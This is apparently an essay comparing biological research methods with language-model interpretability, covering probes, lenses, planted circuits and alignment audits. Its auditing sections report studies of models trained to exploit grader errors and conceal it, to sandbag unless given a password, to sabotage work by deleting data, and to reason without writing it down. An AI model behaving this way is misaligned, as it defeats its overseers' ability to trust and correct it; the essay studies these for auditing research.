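They based their first design on the biological literature and limited data about which genes tolerate disruption. To locate mistakes, they divided it into eight segments and tested each one in an otherwise complete genome. Only one segment produced living cells, and those grew poorly. The researchers had not known about many genes that cells can survive without but need for healthy growth. Also, as in yeast, some genes could do each other's essential jobs.

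After three more rounds of design and testing, they had a working cell with 473 genes, which they reported in 2016. Its population took about three hours to double, compared with one hour for the natural bacterium. Biologists did not know the specific function of 149 of its genes, almost a third, although they knew that the cell needed nearly all of those 149.

Progress since then has been steady but slow. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) report in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* that about 15% of the cell's proteins were still unexplained this August. They proposed functions for about a quarter of these by comparing their sequences and predicted structures with those of known proteins. Shrinking a language model's circuit, as Senthil Kumar does, may likewise leave researchers with a short list of necessary parts whose functions they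 don't know.

Researchers have modelled the minimal cell despite its unexplained genes. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* describes a 2026 simulation of how the cell separates its two copies of DNA. The simulation takes the cell's growth from the average of 50 runs of a fuller model and assumes that DNA copying starts five minutes into a 105-minute cycle. Its users therefore know in advance that it can't predict how cells differ in when they start copying.

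### Sloppy models

A model can predict well even when most of its parameters are unknown. Suppose a cell makes a protein at a rate of $k$ molecules per minute and removes it at a rate of $d$ per minute for each molecule present. The steady number of molecules is $k/d$. If biologists measure a steady level of 100, $k$ might be 10 and $d$ 0.1, or $k$ might be 1,000 and $d$ 10. In both cases, doubling production will raise the level to 200. But the level covers half the distance to its new value in about seven minutes in the first case and about four seconds in the second, so knowing the steady level isn't enough to predict how fast the level will change.

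In practice, data usually contain a little information about the second combination of parameters. Let $u$ and $v$ be the logarithms of $k$ and $d$, measured from their best-fitting values, and suppose that the model's error on the data is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(u-v)^2 + \varepsilon(u+v)^2\right]$$

where $\varepsilon$ is very small. Moving $u$ and $v$ in opposite directions raises the error quickly, so this direction is called stiff. Moving them together hardly changes the error, so that direction is called sloppy. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the parameters can move 1,000 times as far in the sloppy direction as in the stiff one for the same increase in error.

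*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) examined 17 published models of processes such as cell division and daily rhythms. All were sloppy, and in all but one the contrast between the stiffest and sloppiest directions was greater than in this example. An earlier group had fitted one of these models, which has 48 parameters, to 68 data points. The fit left every parameter uncertain by a factor of more than 50, but the model still predicted the effects of interventions precisely enough to be useful, and experiments confirmed some of these predictions.

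Measuring the parameters one at a time can work much less well. If biologists know $k$ and $d$ separately, each to within a factor of two, the predicted level could be anywhere from 25 to 400, so measuring the level directly would be far more informative. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that even one imprecise parameter can ruin a model's predictions. Separate descriptions of a language model's neurons may have the same problem.

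Sloppiness also doesn't provide a short list of important parameters. In the 17 models, the sensitivities were spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, with no obvious gap between important and unimportant directions. The stiff directions usually mixed many parameters.

Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007) argue in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* that modellers need to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, because a sloppy model may predict one thing precisely and another vaguely. One way is to collect many sets of parameters that fit the data and see whether their predictions agree. In the protein example, they would agree about the level but not the timing, so users would know not to rely on the model for timing. But all the sets share the same equations, so agreement between them doesn't show that the modellers included every reaction.

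Neural networks have flat directions too. An attention head's output depends on the matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$ only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. In 2017 Levent Sagun and colleagues measured how sensitive small networks' loss is to their parameters and found a few stiff directions and many nearly flat ones. A researcher might therefore predict a network's loss without knowing most of its parameters precisely. Predicting its behaviour is harder, because a direction that is flat for the average loss may still affect the output on rare prompts.

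### Deep models against simple guesses

Perturbation screens have given biologists enough data to train models that predict the results of experiments nobody has done. Some of these models are foundation models, large neural networks first trained on the gene activity of millions of cells. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

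In the first test, the models had to predict what happens when experimenters increase the activity of two genes at once. They trained on 100 single genes and 62 pairs, and then predicted the results for another 62 pairs. The baseline just added the separate effects:

$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0$$

Here $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the logarithms of gene activity after each single change, and $y_0$ is the same measurement in undisturbed cells. All the deep models had substantially larger errors than this sum.

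By definition, the sum can't predict an interaction. But the researchers found only 5,035 interactions among 124,000 measurements, so ignoring them adds little to the average error. The deep models could have improved on the sum by predicting interactions, but none was better at finding them than a baseline that predicted no change.

The second test used data that included Replogle's screen, and covered single genes whose perturbations were not in the models' training data. No deep model consistently did better than a baseline that predicted the same result for every gene, the average of the training experiments. The most accurate method was a linear model trained on perturbations in a different type of cell. Training on unperturbed cells helped only slightly. For interpretability researchers, this suggests that records of ablations may be more useful for predicting new ablations than even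 very large collections of ordinary activations.

Defenders of deep learning soon responded to such results. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (October 2025) attributes them largely to the scoring methods. Disturbing a gene often affects few others, so a model can get a low average error by making nearly the same prediction every time. *Diversity by Design* (2025) proposes giving more weight to the genes that matter biologically and placing each score on a scale from an uninformative baseline to a positive one.

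Deep models don't always compare better when the scoring is improved. If most perturbations stress cells in a similar way, a model can score well by predicting that shared stress response, without predicting any effect specific to the perturbed gene. Slides from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL, 2025) show that such shared effects inflate one popular score. *Systema*, a framework designed to correct for them, still found that simple averages did about as well as established methods across ten datasets.

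The results from 2026 are also mixed. An April review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the question as open and recommends choosing the score to suit the intended use. In May, *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* reported a more structured deep model that beat several simple methods. In November, *The Delta Gap* tested several deep models on Replogle's data. The best of them had a correlation of 0.211 with the real changes, lower than the 0.267 for the average of the training data.

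A way to tell which predictions to trust may be more useful. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) found that certain models predict well when the true response resembles one in their training data, and poorly otherwise. Biologists can check how far a predicted response is from the nearest one in the training data, and if it is far, they should do the experiment instead of trusting the model.

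A model that accurately predicts the effects of a disturbance may still not help identify its cause. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) discusses a benchmark in which models have to identify the gene whose disturbance caused an observed change. Models designed to predict effects performed close to chance. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, describe a similar gap in physics, where neural networks accurately predicted the paths of planets without learning Newton's laws. Such a network can predict where a familiar planet will go next, but there is little reason to trust its predictions for a solar system with different forces.

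### Whether larger catalogues help

Some systems biologists have doubted that their field was making cells easier to understand. *Half dozen of one, six billion of the other* (2015), an essay in *Genome Research*, argues that large-scale studies had catalogued more and more complexity without reducing it. Small-scale studies had produced attractive models of individual circuits, but researchers had trouble combining them, possibly because the circuits were not separate modules.

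One of the essay's examples is an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reprogrammable chip in the 1990s. After about 4,100 generations, it could distinguish two tones using at most 100 cells. Five of the cells it needed had no connection to the rest of the circuit, so it apparently relied on physical effects that engineers normally ignore. A neural network can't rely on hidden effects in quite this way, since its parameters specify the whole computation. But the example shows that selection can produce a working design without recognisable modules.

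The essay's evidence from human height is closer to the problem with neural networks. Height is strongly inherited, yet 180 genetic variants explained only about an eighth of the genetic variation in height. The rest seemed to come from a huge number of tiny effects, and no single pathway provided a simple explanation.

Others were more hopeful. According to the essay, the biophysicist Rob Phillips thought that many sciences look messy until people have worked on them for decades. His group had used a single principle to explain how *E. coli* regulates certain genes. Oguzhan Atay and Jan Skotheim had argued that many of the gene changes in large datasets might be noise around a core of important circuits. The essay itself favours continuing with small models, perhaps with help from computers that can find patterns in more dimensions than people can picture.

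Later work on height supports both sides. In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues used data from 5.4 million people to find about 12,000 genetic variants associated with height. These predict around 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but only 10–20% among people of other ancestries. The larger catalogue greatly improved prediction without revealing a simple mechanism, and ancestry is one known limit on how well the predictions carry over.

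### Partial models of language models

The simplest partial model of a language model is a linear probe, which estimates one fact from the activations. To build one that detects whether the model is reading a true statement, researchers collect the activations $x$ for many statements labelled true or false, and find the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that make

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

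close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. They then test the probe on new statements, preferably about new topics. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a further check in 2019, which is to train a similar probe on random labels. If it does almost as well, the first probe may have succeeded by memorising its examples.

A probe can accurately detect information that the model never uses. Researchers can test for this by changing the activations along $w$ and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. When Mishra and colleagues did this with their classifier, the intervention worked on only a minority of the problems. Probes can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. In a small pilot for *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved*, a probe on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model fell to chance on questions unlike its training data. Its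 Brier score, an error measure where lower is better, was 0.501, compared with 0.104 for predictions from the model's outward behaviour.

A probe detects only what its makers thought to label. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, instead produces a list of words for the concepts that a model represents in a middle layer. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, a good lens should show "Texas" before the model answers "Austin". A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts:

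$$\bar{J} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial\,\text{output}_i}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the activation at position $i$. Applying $\bar{J}$ to a new activation shows which words it would typically promote.

In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that some positions produce very noisy tables, which spoil this method's average. Their revision, the J++ lens, sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a table for each cluster, and combines the tables using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor results. The revision also changes how the tables are calculated and filters out spurious words. In their tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens, though they present the work as preliminary.

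The revised lens still uses a single table per layer, which limits what it can detect. Suppose an activation raises the score of "Texas" by 1 in half of contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the lens would show no effect, even though the activation changes the score every time. A lens that reports single words may also miss an idea that takes a whole sentence to express.

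Researchers can also look for the direction that represents a concept they have chosen in advance. Anthropic has studied representations of emotion concepts in order to explain why language models sometimes act as if they had emotions. A common way to find a direction for a concept such as fear is to subtract one average from another:

$$v_{\text{fear}} = \bar{x}_{\text{fear}} - \bar{x}_{\text{other}}$$

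The first average comes from activations on texts about frightened people, and the second from activations on other texts. If $v_{\text{fear}}$ represents more than the word "fear", it should also be active in a frightening story that never uses the word. If the vector influences the model's behaviour, adding it to the activations should change the model's answers in a predictable way.

Neither test would show that the model feels anything. The direction could represent a character's fear, or the user's, instead of a state that affects the model's own decisions. The two averages may also differ for reasons other than emotion. If the frightening stories contain more darkness and violence, for instance, the direction will partly represent those, so researchers need comparison texts that differ only in emotion.

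Natural language autoencoders can produce longer descriptions. Anthropic trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. In an autoencoder of this kind, one model writes a description of an activation and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. If $E$ is the writer and $D$ is the reader, the error is

$$\lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$$

A low error on new activations shows that the text carries information about them, but not that the text is true. The two models might develop a private code in which words convey something other than their usual meaning. The model that writes the text might also add plausible details that the activation doesn't contain, especially if they barely worsen the reconstruction. A stronger test is to edit the description, for example by replacing "Texas" with "California", and put the activation reconstructed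 from it back into the original model. If the description means what it appears to mean, that model should now answer "Sacramento".

### Simple laws for whole networks

Some theorists would rather find laws that apply to whole networks than interpret particular activations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes a "learning mechanics" that would predict aggregate quantities, such as a network's loss, from the data, the architecture and the training method. The paper compares learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

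One existing law concerns the stiffest direction of the loss. Consider a single parameter $\theta$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$, where $\lambda$ measures how sharply the loss curves. Each training step moves the parameter downhill by the slope, $\lambda\theta$, times a step size, $\eta$, so its new value is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta$$

If the sharpest curvature $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, each step overshoots by more than the last and training becomes unstable. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks using the full dataset for every step and found that the sharpest curvature typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays near it. With a step size of 0.01, for example, it settles near 200. An engineer can therefore predict this curvature from the step size alone, even in a network with millions of parameters.

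Like the coarse-grained automata, such laws work by leaving out detail. The proposal for learning mechanics allows for this and calls for a theory with explicit limits on where it applies. It also puts accurate predictions of average behaviour ahead of guarantees about the worst case. This is sensible for engineers who want to train networks efficiently, but it makes the laws less useful to an overseer. Two models could have the same loss and curvature even if only one helps people build weapons when they phrase the request as a poem.

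### Explanations that nobody has to understand

The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where Jacob Hilton works, is more concerned with rare failures. Its researchers want formal explanations of networks that a computer can use, whether or not a person can understand them. An explanation could therefore be as long as the network. If the programme succeeded, overseers could predict the behaviour of an irreducibly complex network without a short description of it.

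In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed that such explanations should work by revising estimates. A computer treats two events as independent by default, then corrects its estimate as it receives arguments about how they are connected. Suppose a model does something dangerous only when two internal signals are both active, and each is active on one prompt in 100,000. If the signals are independent, the model behaves dangerously on one prompt in 10 billion. Now suppose an argument shows that an earlier feature, active on one prompt in 10 million, always triggers both signals. The estimate rises at least a thousandfold. At that rate, a test of a million random prompts would still have about a 90% chance of missing the problem, but a model that answers a billion prompts would fail about 100 times.

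These estimates are not proofs. If nobody finds the argument about the shared feature, the computer will assign high confidence to a risk estimate that is far too low. People also can't check an enormous explanation by reading it, so they have to trust the program that evaluates it.

In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the probability of very rare outputs in transformers with up to four layers. One approach extrapolated from the model's internal activations, and another searched for inputs that made the rare output more likely. Both were more accurate than testing random inputs, and the search worked better than the extrapolation.

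## Trials on systems whose workings are already known

When researchers study a language model with a screen or a partial model, they have no known answer to check the result against. They can instead test their methods on a system that somebody already understands, or on one in which they have planted the answer themselves.

### A broken radio

Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined his fellow biologists repairing an old transistor radio with the methods they use on cells. They would buy many identical working radios, open them, and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios and study the ones that stopped playing. Somebody would discover that the music depends on a long extendable object and name it the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory would find radios that play without it but need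 an object made of graphite. After years of argument, a third researcher would find a switch that determines which of the two objects the radio needs. (They are presumably aerials for different wavebands.)

By the end, the biologists would know every part, every connection and what happens when each part is removed. They could replace a part that looked burnt. But a radio can also fail because several adjustable parts are set wrongly, and they couldn't tell this from how the parts look or connect.

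Lazebnik blamed the language biologists used to describe systems. An engineer's circuit diagram follows fixed rules and gives the value of each part, so engineers can calculate what the radio should do and recognise an amplifier in a diagram they have never seen. Biologists drew a favourite protein in the middle of a page with arrows to everything else, and could predict very little from the drawing. Barkai and Leibler's equation for chemotaxis is closer to what he wanted, because experimenters could use it to decide what to measure.

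Neural networks fit this diagnosis only in part. Interpretability researchers already have a complete diagram with the exact value of every connection. They lack the engineer's stock of familiar modules, so they can calculate what the network will do without being able to point to the amplifier. Lazebnik's story is also a thought experiment, and he chose how it ended. (His own radio stayed broken, partly because he had lost its diagram.)

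### Three video games on a simulated chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a real version of the test on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already stripped the chip with acid, photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate it exactly while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

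They also knew what a good explanation would look like, because computer science students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. An arithmetic unit does the sums using adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

In the simulation, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether the game still drew its first picture. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (The counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

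None of the 186 transistors is specific to Donkey Kong, since the same chip runs every game and only the program in the cartridge differs. But a transistor can appear specific to one game. Suppose that a transistor passes on the carry when two numbers add up to 128 or more, and that only Donkey Kong does such a sum while starting up. Disabling the transistor then stops only Donkey Kong, but it would also stop a fourth game that needed such sums to start. A prompt directs a language model partly as a program directs a chip, so an attention head that matters for only one of six tasks may likewise perform a general operation that the other five don't happen to need.

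The other analyses produced results that looked very much like published findings about brains:

- When they sorted one region's transistors by their connections, several types appeared, although the chip has only one physical type.
- A few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording illustrate has a direct role in setting it.
- Average activity in different regions of the chip showed distinct rhythms, which were by-products of the computation.
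- A standard test of whether one signal's past helps to predict another correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
- When they summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns, some patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

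Several of these results are true, and the clock is important, but nobody could work out from them that the chip carries out stored instructions or predict what it would do with a new program. Jonas and Kording mention a demanding test of understanding a part, which is being able to describe its inputs and outputs well enough to build a replacement. None of the analyses came near passing it. The Goodfire researchers who studied neurons in a Qwen model tried something similar when they replaced a neuron's activations with guesses based on its written description.

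### Whether the chip was a fair test

The most obvious objection is that the games were a poor choice of behaviour, and Jonas and Kording largely accept it. Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and they write that the lesions could have been far more informative if the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation. Controlling exactly which code was running would also have helped, as would knowing in advance that processors contain adders and looking for one. They kept to the games because neuroscientists can rarely make an animal use only one function of its brain. Interpretability researchers have more freedom because they can write thousands of prompts that differ only in the numbers to be added. They can also record much more than whether a first picture appears, as biologists did when they moved from measuring the growth of cells to measuring the activity of their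 genes.

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, objects to using a chip as the test system. Engineers design computers in layers and hide each layer's workings from the next, so there is little reason for a transistor's activity to correspond to anything in a game the computer runs. Brains and neural networks change gradually and as a whole, in response to how well the entire system performs. The essay suggests that this ties their parts more closely to the outside world, which would explain why researchers find neurons that respond to particular people in brains and interpretable units in language models.

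This is a plausible reason to expect more from such methods in a neural network. But the essay's evidence is that researchers find more interpretable patterns in networks, and the methods found plenty of patterns in the chip too. Because we don't already know how a language model works, we can't tell how many of its patterns resemble the clock signal and how many resemble the pixel-tracking transistors. The essay concludes that nobody can explain a brain or a language model as clearly as an engineer can explain a chip.

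### A worm with a known wiring diagram

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* since the 1980s. It shows which neurons touch, but often not whether one excites or inhibits another, or how strongly. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured these effects directly. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron and recorded the others in the head. Using 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 passed a strict test for a reliable response.

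They then simulated what the wiring diagram predicts, letting signals travel along every route. Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to respond more strongly. For the exact size of the responses, they measured agreement by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y$ is a measured response, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average response. A perfect model scores 1, and predicting the average for every pair scores 0. The wiring model scored below 0. Agreement was still poor when the researchers fitted the strength and sign of each connection to their own measurements, as long as they added no new connections.

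Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without crossing a synapse. The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing connections, but stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the model predicted would not respond. Those responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms that can't release the chemicals properly, and the mutants' responses overall matched the wiring diagram somewhat better. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, often as fast as other pairs do. A count of motifs in the wiring diagram would miss these links.

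The worms were not quite normal, since they were immobilised during the recordings and the engineered strain crawls at a fifth of the usual speed or less. The simulation may also have used the wrong timings. But many directly connected pairs of neurons showed no response, and that discrepancy doesn't depend on the simulation. The measured effects also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. Modellers can now stimulate the neurons of a simulated worm one at a time and compare the responses with the atlas, as in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*.

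A transformer has no drifting chemicals, so its wiring diagram can't be incomplete in the way the worm's is. But even a complete diagram is not enough, as the chip shows. The difference between a direct connection and a total effect, seen in the worm, also applies to transformers. Two components with a weak direct connection may affect each other strongly through the layers between them, and researchers have to intervene to find out whether they do.

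### Networks with planted circuits

Researchers can also build a transformer around a known answer. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs calculates what share of the tokens so far are "x". An MLP layer gives each token a mark $m_j$, which is 1 for "x" and 0 for anything else, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks:

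$$s_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} m_j$$

The head outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2 for the text "a x x b". A method for finding circuits should pick out only that MLP layer and that head.

Compiled transformers are much tidier than trained ones, because each variable in the program gets its own place in the residual stream. In 2024 Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues trained more realistic networks for a benchmark called InterpBench. They assigned each variable in a program to a component of the network. During training, they copied that component's activation from one input's run into another's and adjusted the parameters until the output matched what the program would produce if the variable were swapped in the same way. They also swapped the activations of components with no assigned variable, and trained the network until this didn't change the output.

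This procedure ensures that the network's circuit is known, but it also trains away self-repair. If a backup head restored the original output after a swap, the output would no longer match the program's, and training would correct the mismatch. A method could therefore find every circuit in such a benchmark and still miss the backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, used a model with known features instead of a known program. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and, for each token, let only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer contribute to the layer's output. That output is then exactly the sum of eight known vectors, which sparse autoencoders and transcoders are supposed to recover. They gave both methods the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. For each neuron,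 they measured the cosine similarity between its output vector and the nearest entry in the learned dictionary, where 1 is a perfect match.

The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. A dictionary of random directions would score about 0.23. The transcoder probably did better because it learns from the layer's input as well as its output. The autoencoder still reconstructed the layer's output with an error of under 4%, so a dictionary can reproduce activations accurately even when most of its entries point in the wrong directions. In an ordinary model, researchers don't even know the correct number of features.

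### Audits for hidden objectives

In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another group tries to discover it. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the automated graders that score answers during training, and to conceal that it did so. Three of four teams worked out the hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. Because only one team lacked access to the weights and data, the comparison can't show which kind of access mattered most.

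Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single AI agent won the same game 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Single agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses. To win, the agents needed interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so the win rates may overstate their ability.

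Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested tools on a much more varied set of 56 models in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour through either fictional documents that described it or example conversations, then trained the models not to confess, some more strongly than others. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

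| Tool available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, from varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, from varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Agent's side supplies the start of the model's answers, in varied ways | 51.6% |
| Results from a separate program that tests for bad behaviour | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

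The three best tools all used varied prompts written by a second AI model, and none relied on the internals of the model being studied. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Interpretability tools helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training, they slightly lowered it. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the number of successful runs out of 16 rose from one to eight with a sparse autoencoder, but to 15 with two of the prompting tools.

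Useful evidence did not always lead to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only on the given tests. The autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Similarly, analyses of the microprocessor detected its clock but gave no indication of what the chip used it for.

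### False alarms and lost evidence

Every model in AuditBench has something to find, so its success rates don't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of one's abilities. Two of the paper's five models underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors.

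The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models and classified only one correctly. They missed one of the sandbaggers and wrongly classified all three harmless models as sandbaggers. After another 80 hours, during which they could train the models, they classified two correctly. Classifying every model as harmless would have been correct for three. Probes of the models' activations gave some correct warnings, but the odd habits also triggered warnings.

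Training a model on a single correct answer from the test was the most useful technique. It restored the full performance of every sandbagger, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. That could be enough for an overseer who only wants to know how capable a model is.

Auditors did much better against models that did not hide their behaviour. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent on its own flagged only one saboteur. Its conversations with the other two contained clear sabotage, and even statements of intent, but the agent lost this evidence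 when it summarised about 2,100 conversations per model. The researcher found it by reading the most suspicious conversations.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports one success from examining the inside of a network. Its method subtracts whatever a dictionary of features from other models can explain and searches the remainder for something new. The researchers planted objectives, such as promoting a fictional brand of dessert, in two models, and the feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. But they produced the ranking by comparing texts that displayed the objective with texts that didn't, and an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong has no such texts to compare.

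### From planted behaviour to behaviour nobody planned

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its representations, whereas behaviour that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. Planted behaviours may also be unusually hard to find if researchers try to defeat the auditors, as Taylor and colleagues did, because nobody does that when a behaviour arises by accident.

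How a behaviour is planted in a model can affect an audit's success as much as the auditor's tools do. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it, but 22.2% for models that learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. Nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour is more like one that arose by itself.

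Planting a behaviour carelessly can also make a good tool look bad. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one for deciding when to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' ability to hold a normal conversation. Wang and colleagues taught the same rules by a gentler method and tested the logit lens, which applies a model's final matrix to activations in a middle layer to see which words those activations make most likely. The lens became better at revealing the rule, and it improved most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In another collection, though, some models carried obvious traces of the planted behaviour in their activations on unrelated text, which would make a tool look better than it is.

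One of their remedies is to blend the weights of the trained model, $W_t$, with those of the original, $W_0$:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_t$$

The planted behaviour is at full strength when $q = 1$ and absent when $q = 0$. At some value in between, the model may keep most of the behaviour and recover most of its other abilities.

Because of these differences, a success rate on planted behaviours can't be applied directly to natural ones, but a low rate is still a reason to reject a tool. If an automated auditor misses saboteurs that don't try to hide, as the one at Anthropic did, nobody should rely on it alone to find something subtler. A tool deserves more trust if it works on behaviours planted in several different ways and seldom flags models that have none.

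There is also some direct evidence that audits can find behaviour nobody planted. Anthropic built another agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours. When Anthropic used it on Claude 4, it found that some conversations drifted into what Anthropic calls "spiritual bliss", a tendency nobody had deliberately trained in. Nobody knows what the agent missed in Claude 4, because there is no full list of that model's behaviours.

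Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake, and their method might help auditors. Suppose that two teams audit the same model independently. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ behaviours, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one team finds 12 behaviours, the other finds 10, and six are the same, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16, which suggests that about four remain. The estimate will usually be too low, because a behaviour that is easy for one team to find is probably easy for the other. A behaviour that neither team's tools could reveal would not affect the estimate.

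## Overseeing deployed models without a full explanation

Developers release models before anyone has found all of their behaviours, and then have to decide what each model is allowed to do. Interpretability researchers once hoped to support these decisions with a complete account of how a network works. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since turned to narrower problems that they expect to solve sooner.

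### Two changes of direction

Google DeepMind's team announced its change of approach on 1 December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes near-complete reverse engineering as still far out of reach and attributes the field's useful results to highly incomplete understanding. The team now starts with a safety problem and chooses a measurable proxy task that researchers can attempt on today's models. Success at the task should show real progress on the problem. For example, researchers who want to catch models that scheme against their developers might use an auditing game as the proxy task. The team first tries the methods that take the least effort, including ones that don't examine the network's internals.

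A disappointing experience with sparse autoencoders helped persuade them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalls that his team spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but learned little about whether they were useful. The team learned more by testing them on tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting new explanations, but linear probes and steering vectors worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. (A steering vector is a direction added to or subtracted from a model's activations to change its behaviour.) Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

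Anthropic's team, which had long aimed at full decomposition, described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One priority is to detect when a model is misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) but does not put this into words. Overseers have relied heavily on models' written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

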